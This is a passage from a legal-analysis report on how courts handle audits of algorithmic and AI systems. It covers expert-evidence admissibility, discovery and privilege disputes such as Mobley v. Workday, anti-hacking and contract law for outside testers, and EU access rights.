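But the same factors also explain the results without a double standard. STRmix had extensive testing on samples with known answers, while Murphy had 57 comparisons and admitted they were too few. The database in *Freeman* would have been unacceptable as evidence on any subject. Courts have accepted better-tested methods from plaintiffs too. In *Clerveaux*, for example, the Second Circuit accepted estimates of race from a method with a long record of published research.

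The second explanation fits *Kaplan* and *Freeman* better, because both audits had basic faults. The difference in how the Sixth Circuit treated incomplete testing is harder to explain, but a few cases cannot establish a general bias against audits. Auditors do have a practical disadvantage, because a software company can spread the cost of dozens of validation studies over thousands of cases. A plaintiff may need an audit designed for one defendant, though using a published method reduces the cost.

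### Audits scored by another AI model

Auditors of chatbots may have a second AI model score thousands of answers, which adds another source of error. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers given to each of two groups of invented users seeking housing, and 4% of the answers to each group are discouraging. The scoring model catches all of those, but it also wrongly marks 5% of the harmless answers to the first group and 10% of the harmless answers to the second. The auditor would report rates of 8.8% and 13.6%, a gap of more than three standard deviations, although the chatbot treated the groups alike. The auditor can detect this error by having people score a random sample from each group without knowing which group each answer came from.

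If an expert presents the scores, Rule 702 already applies, and the expert has to be able to defend them. In a 2023 bankruptcy case over the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, a judge excluded an expert's AI-written valuation report but still let the expert testify. According to MagLaw, the report did not cite the facts or data behind its conclusions, and the expert had not reviewed the underlying sources.

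The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to cover cases where a party instead submits an AI system's output with no expert to question. It would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers "without an expert witness" and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. Courts could admit this evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The rule would exempt "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as electronic scales. An audit scored by AI would fall under the rule only if nobody testified as an expert about the scores.

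The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal:

- The Justice Department said that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need, as Williams (2026), in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, reports. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant.
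- The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, objected that "machine-generated" was so vague that it could include a computer printout.
- A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) wanted standards written specifically for machines instead of ones borrowed from human experts.
- Other commenters feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with AI output.

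The objection that proposed Rule 707 duplicates Rule 702 is weaker when no expert testifies, because Rule 702 is written for witnesses. But the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal, and in June its parent committee sent it back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee planned a small conference on the draft that autumn.

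The 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* includes a guide to AI in which Baker and Hobart give federal judges questions to ask but no fixed standard for admission. One question is whether a party is using a model for the purpose its designers intended. An auditor who used a general-purpose chatbot for scoring should expect that question. Baker and Hobart also advise judges to examine each AI system in its actual setting instead of simply relying on precedent, partly because developers keep changing their systems. A validation study of last year's scoring model may therefore be weak evidence of how this year's performs.

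### Expert evidence at class certification

Courts also disagree about when an audit must satisfy Rule 702. Plaintiffs who want to sue on behalf of a large group must first persuade a judge to certify a class, and they often use an expert to show that the same practice affected everyone. The Seventh Circuit held in *American Honda v. Allen* (2010) that if certification depends on the expert's testimony, the judge must decide whether it is admissible before ruling on certification. The Ninth Circuit held in *Sali v. Corona Regional Medical Center* (2018) that evidence at this stage need not be admissible, although the judge should consider its reliability when weighing it.

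Certification greatly increases what a defendant stands to lose and can push it to settle, so weak expert evidence may in practice decide the case. But certification is a preliminary decision that the judge can revisit, and the plaintiffs may not yet have all the company's data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the Supreme Court to take up the question in *Noohi* and require full compliance with Rule 702. In April 2026, the Court declined to hear the case.

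The Ninth Circuit's rule applies to the suit against Workday, so the plaintiffs' expert may be able to support the proposed nationwide classes with an analysis that is not yet admissible at trial. Judge Lin could still find the analysis too weak to show that Workday's tools treated applicants in a common way.

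## Access through the courts: trade secrets, customer data and privilege

A plaintiff's expert can analyse only the records the plaintiff has obtained. In most suits over software, the defendant or its customers hold the system, the record of its decisions and any tests of it. When plaintiffs request this material in discovery, companies often object that the plaintiff does not need it, or that it is a trade secret, belongs to someone else or is privileged.

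### What a party must show

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged, even if the material would not be admissible at trial. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and existing access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The party asking a judge to compel production must first show relevance and proportionality, as Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler noted in a 19 May 2025 order in the Workday case. Rule 34 limits production to what is in a party's "possession, custody, or control".

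Whether a discovery request is proportional depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove. Applicants suing over a screening tool have a good argument for getting several years of scores and outcomes, because they cannot calculate selection rates without them. Their argument for getting the source code is weaker at that stage, but they may need it, or a chance to run the model, later to show which input caused the disparity or to build a less discriminatory alternative. A trade secret does not automatically defeat such a request in a federal civil case, because the judge can issue a protective order limiting who sees the material.

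### The circular problem

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng describe a "Catch-22" in these disputes. A plaintiff must explain why the requested material matters before the company has to disclose it, but often cannot do so without seeing it. They call the result the privatization of proof, because the company in effect decides what the court can learn.

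In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a Canadian immigration case, officers had used a program called Chinook that condensed each visa application into a spreadsheet row and offered standard reasons for refusal. The government said that Chinook only displayed information and that officers made the decisions. The Federal Court agreed and did not grant access to the spreadsheets, which the department deleted daily, or to the officers' working notes, which it considered irrelevant. Mehrara's lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, questioned whether officers who saw only a truncated row were exercising their own judgement. Mehrara needed to know what the officer had seen in order to show that the display had influenced the decision.

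The State Farm case has a similar problem, because the judge postponed discovery of claims data until the parties had identified tools that only State Farm could name.

Scoles's *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2026) reviews rulings on discovery about algorithms and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Scoles argues that the existing rules have coped well and that well-prepared plaintiffs in housing cases should be able to get the information they need. Scoles thinks it is harder to gather enough facts before filing to survive a motion to dismiss. The two accounts partly agree, since a plaintiff who lacks information when writing the complaint also needs information in order to obtain it, only at an earlier stage. Cen and colleagues rely on selected cases, so their study cannot show how often judges refuse access, but it does show that surviving a motion to dismiss does not guarantee useful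 discovery.

### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test that a judge could apply to any request for access to an AI system.

1. The judge compares what each side has of seven things: the model, data, documentation, logs of the system in use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The request fails if the plaintiff could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
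2. The judge compares the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce the events behind the claim. The benefit of access is what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate it. The risk is the company's expected financial loss from granting it.
3. The company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing. The substitute must be equally useful for what the plaintiff wants to prove and must not have a lower ratio of benefit to risk.

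At the second step, the request passes if:

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

Suppose applicants sue over a screening tool built on a large AI model, and they need at least the past scores and outcomes. The test gives these results with invented figures.

| Access | Plaintiff's cost to recreate it | Company's expected loss | Ratio | Result |
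|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores and outcomes | $1 million | $50,000 | 20 | Minimum |
| Supervised test runs | $3 million | $100,000 | 30 | Passes |
| Screening tool's source code | $10 million | $2 million | 5 | Fails |
| Copy of the underlying AI model | $500 million | $20 million | 25 | Passes |

The first three results are sensible, but the last is not. The copy of the model passes because it was expensive to train, although it may add little to what the past scores would prove. Cen and colleagues expect the third step to keep access to a minimum, but in this example it would not. If the company offered the past scores instead, the ratio would drop from 25 to 20, and the substitute would fail the test.

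The first step is also hard to apply, because the judge must predict, before anyone has examined the evidence, whether the plaintiff could prove the claim with the same access as the company. Cen and colleagues leave the chance of success out of the second step because nobody can determine it in advance, yet their first step depends on a similar prediction.

A judge could still use parts of the test without calculating a ratio. The list of seven things would help identify what a plaintiff lacks. A plaintiff who has permission to test a model but cannot afford the computing power is little better off than one without permission. The idea of substitutes is also practical, and courts already use something like it. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment discrimination case, the judge had the employer restore a sample of its backup tapes to see whether the emails on them were worth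 the expense, then made the employee pay part of the cost of restoring more.

Substitutes for handing over data can create problems too. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data instead of handing the data over. The newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching before the programs and results on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other. The parties later moved to a system in which the newspapers supply web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles and OpenAI searches for them. This spares the newspapers much of the work, but it could miss articles that other websites had paraphrased.

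### Two rulings on the same DNA software

Two state appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about access to TrueAllele, the DNA program that the Third Circuit later accepted in *Anderson*. Both cases were criminal, so the defendants had constitutional rights that a civil plaintiff lacks, but civil cases involve similar arguments about access.

In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder, relying on DNA from the victim. His expert wanted TrueAllele's source code, and the trial judge ordered its disclosure. The California Court of Appeal reversed that order in *People v. Chubbs* (2015). It required Chubbs to show specifically that the code was relevant and necessary, and held that he had not. The expert could consult published articles, patent documents and validation studies. According to Cen and colleagues, the court also thought that the expert's evident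 understanding of TrueAllele's method undercut her claim to need the code. On that reasoning, the knowledge an expert needs to make a precise request also weakens her case for getting the code.

A published method does not fully determine what a program does. Slides by Cybergenetics, TrueAllele's developer, list the results of nine methods on the DNA data from Chubbs's case. All nine pointed towards him, but the likelihood ratios ranged from ten thousand to 1.6 quintillion, and two versions of one program differed by a factor of more than 1,600. An expert who understands the general approach therefore cannot predict the number a particular program will produce. The figures do not show that TrueAllele was wrong, and most of the ratios would be powerful evidence against Chubbs. He pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury had to assess the result.

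In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey let an independent expert examine TrueAllele's code before the hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to admit, according to *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. The clinic had filed a brief on behalf of the non-profit Upturn supporting that outcome.

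The case differed from *Chubbs* in two ways. First, the court found that Mark Perlin, the developer of TrueAllele, was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. Perlin had a financial interest in the program, so using his studies to deny an outside review would have been circular. Second, Pickett's lawyers could point to an error in a comparable program. Reviewers of the source code of FST, a DNA program used in New York City, had discovered that it dropped some of the less informative data, which could overstate the evidence against a defendant. The documentation had not disclosed this. Judge Fasciale wrote that such examples showed "software is not immune from error", in a passage quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

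*Pickett* has the better reasoning on the validation studies. A developer's studies can be sound, but the opposing party needs some way to check them. The ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* makes the same criticism of *Chubbs*. But the argument for access weakens as independent evidence accumulates. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit had many more studies to rely on when it held that the defence did not need the code.

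Neither state ruling settles the question elsewhere. *Chubbs* is unpublished, and California's rules generally forbid parties to cite such opinions. Another California appeals court later went further in a murder case involving the rival program STRmix. It told the trial judge to refuse the defence access to the program, its source code and the developer's internal validation studies, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

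The reasoning in *Chubbs* could help a plaintiff challenging a screening tool, even though the court refused access. It refused because it thought the published studies were an adequate substitute. Many hiring and tenant-screening products have no comparable studies, so their makers cannot easily argue the same. A plaintiff could strengthen a request for access by identifying a known fault in a similar system, as Pickett did.

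### Secret scores and due process

When a public body uses a secret system, the person affected can also argue that the secrecy violates due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away a person's liberty or property.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected that argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Before sentencing Eric Loomis, a judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer kept secret how the program calculated scores. The court held that Loomis had enough opportunity to challenge the score because he could see it, check the answers and criminal history that went into it, and consult earlier validation studies.

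Those checks could reveal a wrong date of birth or a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not whether the program gave too much weight to a correct fact or predicted poorly for people like Loomis. The court recognised some of these limits and required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that the method was proprietary, that the scores reflected group data, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that it needed regular adjustment as populations changed. These warnings may lead a judge to give a score less weight, but they do not help a defendant show that a particular score is wrong.

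A federal judge in Texas was more receptive in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. SAS treated its code and equations as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. Because the teachers' scores depended on one another, correcting one could require rerunning the whole analysis, which the district had told teachers it would not do.

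The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due process claim, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. They did not have to prove that any score was wrong. He did not order SAS to publish its method, reasoning that if secret algorithms prevented a fair procedure, the district should stop using them for such decisions and SAS could keep its secrets. The case settled that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

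This reasoning avoids the circular problem because the secrecy itself supports the claim. The two decisions also conflict less than they first seem to, because the Wisconsin score was one consideration among several and could not determine the sentence, while a Houston score could be the basis for dismissal. But constitutional due process binds public bodies, so someone rejected by a private landlord or employer must find a right to information elsewhere.

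### The Workday discovery order

The fullest federal ruling on access to a company's own bias tests is Judge Beeler's order of 29 May 2026 in *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs wanted Workday's test data, code and results, and its customers' records of job applicants. When they first asked, a year earlier, Judge Beeler declined to order production and asked for more detailed briefs. The plaintiffs caused some of the delay themselves by never filing theirs and, it seems, by leaving some of the documents Workday did produce unopened for months.

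Workday objected that the bias tests were irrelevant. Judge Beeler disagreed, finding that they had "at least some probative value" even if they were not the best evidence of disparate impact, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) and to Favro, in *AI Governance*. But she held that attorney-client privilege protected all three kinds of test material. As Maatman and colleagues report, she relied on three facts:

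- Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which went beyond merely telling engineers to run a test.
- The purpose of the tests was to obtain legal advice rather than to serve the business.
- Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). They said that code written by data scientists was engineering work, regardless of who supervised it. Judge Beeler answered that *Upjohn* concerned what employees had told lawyers, whereas the lawyers in this case had selected the data themselves. She preferred *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004), in which a federal court in Georgia distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. Those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

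The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege, partly by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned its bias testing. Judge Beeler held that referring to the existence of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be unbiased. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter by a law firm that defends employers, warns that a company that made that argument would put the privilege at risk. The plaintiffs' other waiver arguments, which concerned audit data from 2023 and 2024 that Workday had not kept and test data that had gone to an outside auditor, also failed.

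The dispute over customers' records depended on Workday's standard contract, under which each customer owns its data and Workday may disclose it when the law requires. The plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet this condition, so Workday had control of the data. Judge Beeler held that control meant a legal right to obtain the data on demand, which Workday lacked. Customers could go to court to stop a disclosure.

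The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's own workforce filings, including its EEO-1 reports and its documents for the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so the judge found the filings relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. The filings are a poor substitute for the tests, because EEO-1 reports leave out applicants the software rejected and do not record age, the basis of the group action. A final request, for applicants' names and other identifying details, was moot because the plaintiffs had said in subpoenas to other companies that they did not need names.

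The plaintiffs objected to the order on 12 June. Three days later, Judge Lin directed Workday to respond on control over customers' data. On 24 June she called Judge Beeler's decision "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh. The "clearly erroneous or contrary to law" standard is deferential, and the order does not bind other courts.

### What the order leaves open to plaintiffs

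Favro, who advises on discovery disputes, calls the privilege ruling "striking" because the court could have treated the test data as underlying facts. He contrasts it with a 2025 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which a judge refused to treat a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as privileged. Lawyers had little or no part in creating it.

The order protects both the lawyers' choice of tests and the results, but its reasoning fits the choices better. A lawyer's decision to compare applicants over 50 with everyone else might reveal a legal theory, while a finding that the tool recommended one group 30% less often would reveal much less about the lawyer's thinking. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) emphasises that the privilege does not cover raw facts, so plaintiffs can in principle run the comparison themselves. But many of those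 facts are in the customers' records, which the same order treated as outside Workday's control.

The plaintiffs must therefore subpoena employers one by one. They can identify these employers because Judge Lin ordered Workday in 2025 to produce a list of customers that had enabled its AI features, as HR Dive reports. But some of the subpoenaed companies replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to solve this together, which leaves the plaintiffs without an order against anyone. She could have done more to stop Workday and its customers from each sending the plaintiffs to the other, for example by setting a deadline for a joint plan.

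The privilege is reasonable because a company that expects to hand its bias tests to future plaintiffs may decide not to test at all, and its lawyers cannot give useful advice about a risk they have not measured. But the conditions for keeping the privilege may make the tests less useful for fixing the product, since engineers who never see the results cannot act on them. Workday limited access to people who needed the material for legal advice, and Favro recommends that other companies do so too. AI developers may face the same choice with their dangerous-capability evaluations.

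A company can also publish favourable tests while keeping others confidential. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside firm's analysis, completed in March 2026, of one of the tools in the lawsuit. The firm found "no evidence of disparate impact". The analysis covered only Workday's own applicants in the New York City area over six months, for the five types of job with the most applications, and Workday cautions that results may differ for other employers. The firm compared groups by race and gender but not by age, so its analysis does not address the age claim. The published analysis may be accurate, but the plaintiffs cannot check whether the privileged tests agree with it.

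The privilege probably wouldn't cover tests that a company runs as routine business or prepares for a regulator. Laws that require audits therefore make it harder to keep every result secret. The Uniform Guidelines also let federal agencies infer adverse impact when an employer has failed to keep the required data, but this remedy will disappear at the federal level if the EEOC completes its repeal of the Guidelines.

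### The right to an explanation in Europe

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", without having to sue for discrimination. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the assessment, it cited trade secrets. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough. A suitable explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed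 the result, for example whether she would have passed with a longer history at the same address.

A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a national law, such as Austria's, may not decide this in advance by generally excluding access to trade secrets.

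This procedure addresses part of the problem that Cen and colleagues describe, because the person need not prove that the secret material is important before a neutral decision-maker examines it. A US judge can also inspect disputed documents privately, but normally considers doing so only after someone has sued and made a sufficiently specific request.

The European right would be more useful to someone like Loomis, who wanted to understand his own score, than to the plaintiffs suing Workday. An explanation of one person's result does not show how the system treated others, so it cannot by itself establish a disparity between groups. The right also covers only automated decisions, and a company may argue that a person made the decision. The Court limited that defence in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws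 strongly on it. A tenant-screening company whose customers nearly always follow its recommendations would therefore find it harder to attribute the decision to the landlord in Europe than CoreLogic did in Connecticut.

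## Tests run from outside: permission and staged results

People who cannot get a company's records can test its system from outside by opening accounts, buying advertisements or typing prompts. The company may object that the tester had no permission, because its terms of service forbid fake accounts or automated data collection. It may also object that the tester manufactured the result by using the system in a way no ordinary customer would.

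### Terms of service and computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. If authorisation depends on a website's terms, an auditor who opens a fake account on a site that bans them may be committing a federal crime. Christian Sandvig, lead author of the 2014 paper that proposed auditing internet platforms, challenged the Act in 2016 with other researchers. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or sex.

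In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that this plan would not violate the Act. He reasoned that terms of service are long and change often, so they give users poor warning of a crime, and that treating them as binding would let every website decide what counts as a crime. Bates read the Act as covering people who get past a real barrier, such as a password check. He therefore did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the plan.

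The Supreme Court narrowed the Act for the whole country in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money, against his department's policy. Six justices held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. Their test was whether the "gates" to that part of the computer were up or down. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can consist of contract terms, so the decision supports *Sandvig* but does not settle the point. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not charge people merely for breaking a website's terms. An auditor who opens fake accounts on a site anyone can join now faces a low risk of prosecution, though the risk is higher for one who borrows a login or evades a block.

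### What a platform can claim in contract

A company can still sue an auditor for breach of contract. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, opened a Twitter account in 2019, which meant accepting terms that prohibited scraping, the automated copying of data from a website. For a report in February 2023, it scraped the posts of ten banned accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company. It estimated that the accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X Corp., as Musk renamed the company, sued for "at least tens of millions of dollars" in advertising revenue that it said it had lost because of CCDH's publications.

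Judge Charles Breyer of the federal trial court in San Francisco dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". His ruling, *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (FindLaw), first applied a California statute that lets judges quickly end weak suits over speech on public issues. He treated the scraping as newsgathering, which the statute protects even if the method was improper, so X had to show that it would probably win.

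The contract claim then failed on damages. A party can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract, and in 2019 nobody could have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and restore banned accounts. The First Amendment was a second obstacle. Advertisers had reacted to the report, not to the scraping, and X admitted that it had alleged no loss from the scraping alone. A company seeking compensation for damage to its reputation must meet the stricter requirements of defamation law, and X had not claimed defamation.

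This gives auditors only limited protection. Breyer did not decide whether the Center had broken the contract, or whether a ban on scraping violates public policy. He also distinguished cases in which plaintiffs had recovered direct costs. Planned Parenthood, for example, recovered the cost of extra security from activists who had secretly filmed its staff, because it would have needed the security even if they had never released the films. A platform might likewise recover its costs from an auditor's fake accounts if it can show what they were. X has also tried to set damages in advance. Since November 2024, its terms have included a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms and views more than a million posts in 24 hours.

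X appealed, and the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute defended the dismissal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). At oral argument in autumn 2026, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court had not ruled by early December.

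Scraping public pages and logging in under a false name carry different risks. In 2024 another federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, as Courthouse News reported. He reasoned that X could not use a contract to create its own copyright in posts that belonged to its users. But in 2022 a judge ruled that hiQ, which analysed LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through contractors who used false identities. Many audits with test accounts also use false identities. A platform can also close an auditor's accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising.

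### Whether a court will consider unauthorised findings

A court may also refuse to consider an audit's results if the auditor broke the rules. Le Merrer and colleagues explain that French civil courts expect parties to gather evidence lawfully and fairly, and a judge may reject, for instance, camera footage that an employer recorded without telling staff. But a judge can admit such evidence if the violation was necessary, meaning that the party had no other way to support the claim, and proportionate to what was at stake. France's highest court confirmed in December 2023 that this test also covers evidence obtained unfairly, such as a secret recording.

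The test favours the least intrusive design. An auditor who copied a million real profiles could fail it if fifty invented ones would have answered the question. Le Merrer and colleagues argue that once the evidence is admitted, the breach should not reduce its weight if anyone can repeat the query by hand and get the same answer. The auditor may still be personally liable, because the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, but not independent researchers.

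US civil courts seldom exclude evidence just because a private party broke a contract to get it. The parties more often dispute whether the test was fair.

### Permission by statute in Europe

The European Union gives some researchers a legal right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and offers two routes:

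- Researchers, including those at non-profits, can ask a platform for access to data that is already public on its site.
- Researchers at research organisations can apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator vets the project and sends the platform a request. The platform may object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

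The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Enforcement so far has concerned the first route. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. X had tried to enforce a similar clause in California. The other grounds for the fine were X's paid verification badges and its advertising archive. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in early 2026.

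Article 40 would not have helped most of the plaintiffs in the American discrimination cases. It does not cover tenant-screening or hiring software, and researchers may use the internal data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, not to collect evidence for a private claim. But they must publish their results free of charge, and a claimant could cite them.

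### Possibility and frequency

A test can show possibility, which is that a system can do something, or frequency, which is how often it does so in real use. One genuine instance proves possibility. Frequency requires a representative test, in which the accounts, prompts or cases resemble those of real users, or a correction for the difference:

frequency in real use = sum, over each kind of use, of (its share of real use × the rate of the result in that kind of use)

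Suppose a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article in 40% of attempts with a specially built type of prompt and never with any other, and 1 in 100,000 real prompts is of that type. The chatbot would then reproduce an article in response to 4 of every million real prompts. A tester who presented 40% as the rate for ordinary users would overstate it by a factor of 100,000. But the company could not dismiss the problem as theoretical, because at a billion prompts a day the chatbot would reproduce an article 4,000 times a day.

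Failing to produce a result in testing does not prove that the result is impossible. If a tester draws 3,000 real prompts at random and none leads to a copied article, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers who want to know what a system can do therefore search for conditions that produce the behavior, a practice AI developers call elicitation. This is a sound way to show that a behavior is possible, but companies can easily portray it as staging.

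### Advertisements beside extremist posts

In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, published screenshots of advertisements for IBM, Apple, Oracle and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts on X. IBM and several other large companies stopped advertising there. Within days, X sued Media Matters in federal court in Texas.

According to X, Media Matters had used an account old enough to escape a filter for new users. The account followed only 30 others, all extremists or large brands, and its operator kept scrolling and refreshing until the advertisements appeared beside the posts. X calculated that the account received 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as a typical user. X also said that the account's operator was the only one of its more than 500 million monthly users to have seen the IBM, Comcast and Oracle advertisements beside the posts in question.

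X concedes that the advertisements did appear there but objects that Media Matters presented a rare result as ordinary. In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the suit. For the purpose of that ruling, he accepted as true X's allegation that the images misrepresented what an average user sees. X also had a stronger legal position than it did against CCDH. It claimed business disparagement, which puts the truth of the report at issue, and the federal appeals court for Texas had held in 2019 that the state's anti-SLAPP law, which limits suits over speech, does not apply in federal court.

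X also sued over the report in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters persuaded a federal judge in California to block those suits, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that order in December 2025. MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025) reports that the court held Media Matters had waited too long to invoke the clause in X's terms about where to sue, after litigating in Ireland for over a year. Neither the Ninth Circuit's ruling nor O'Connor's decided whether the report was misleading. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

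Media Matters could have made its test much easier to defend by disclosing the account it used, the 30 accounts that account followed and the number of times it refreshed the feed. The screenshots would still have shown that X's safeguards could fail, although they might have alarmed advertisers less.

### Prompts that reproduced articles

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of articles that OpenAI's GPT-4 had reproduced nearly word for word. In a typical test, the newspaper typed the opening of an article and the model continued it.

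OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that broke its terms of use and often contained parts of the articles. It had already called such copying a rare bug. These are good objections to any claim about how often ordinary users receive copied articles, but they do not explain how the model produced the copies. If a prompt contains only an article's first paragraph and the model reproduces the tenth, the model must have retained the text in some form.

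In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan let the main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. The newspaper's own prompts were not enough to prove that claim, which requires that other people also obtained copies. Stein found it plausible that they had and that OpenAI had reason to know.

The newspapers and other plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT's records to find out what users had received and to answer the accusation that they had manufactured their evidence. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A sample that large can reveal rare events. If the chatbot reproduced an article in 4 of every million conversations, the sample should contain about 80 cases.

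Two European rulings of November 2025 show that the weight of staged results depends on the legal claim. GEMA, a German music rights society, had used simple prompts to make ChatGPT return the lyrics of nine songs. A Munich court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. On that theory, it did not matter how often users asked for lyrics. In London, Getty Images showed that the image generator Stable Diffusion could produce pictures bearing Getty's watermarks. The High Court asked whether real users in the United Kingdom had received such pictures, and found only limited trade mark infringement involving older versions of the model.

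### Decoy accounts that posed as children

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, after investigators set up Facebook and Instagram accounts for invented children. The state alleged that the accounts received sexually suggestive content and requests to share pornography, and that three men solicited the supposed children for sex, KVIA reports. Authorities arrested the men in May 2024, two of them at a motel where they allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl.

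Meta attacked the ethics of the investigation and accused the state of selecting its evidence. How strong such an objection is depends on how the decoy accounts behaved. An account that seeks out predators shows only that they can be found, while one that waits for messages shows that strangers approach children unprompted. Even then, a few decoys cannot show how many real children receive such messages.

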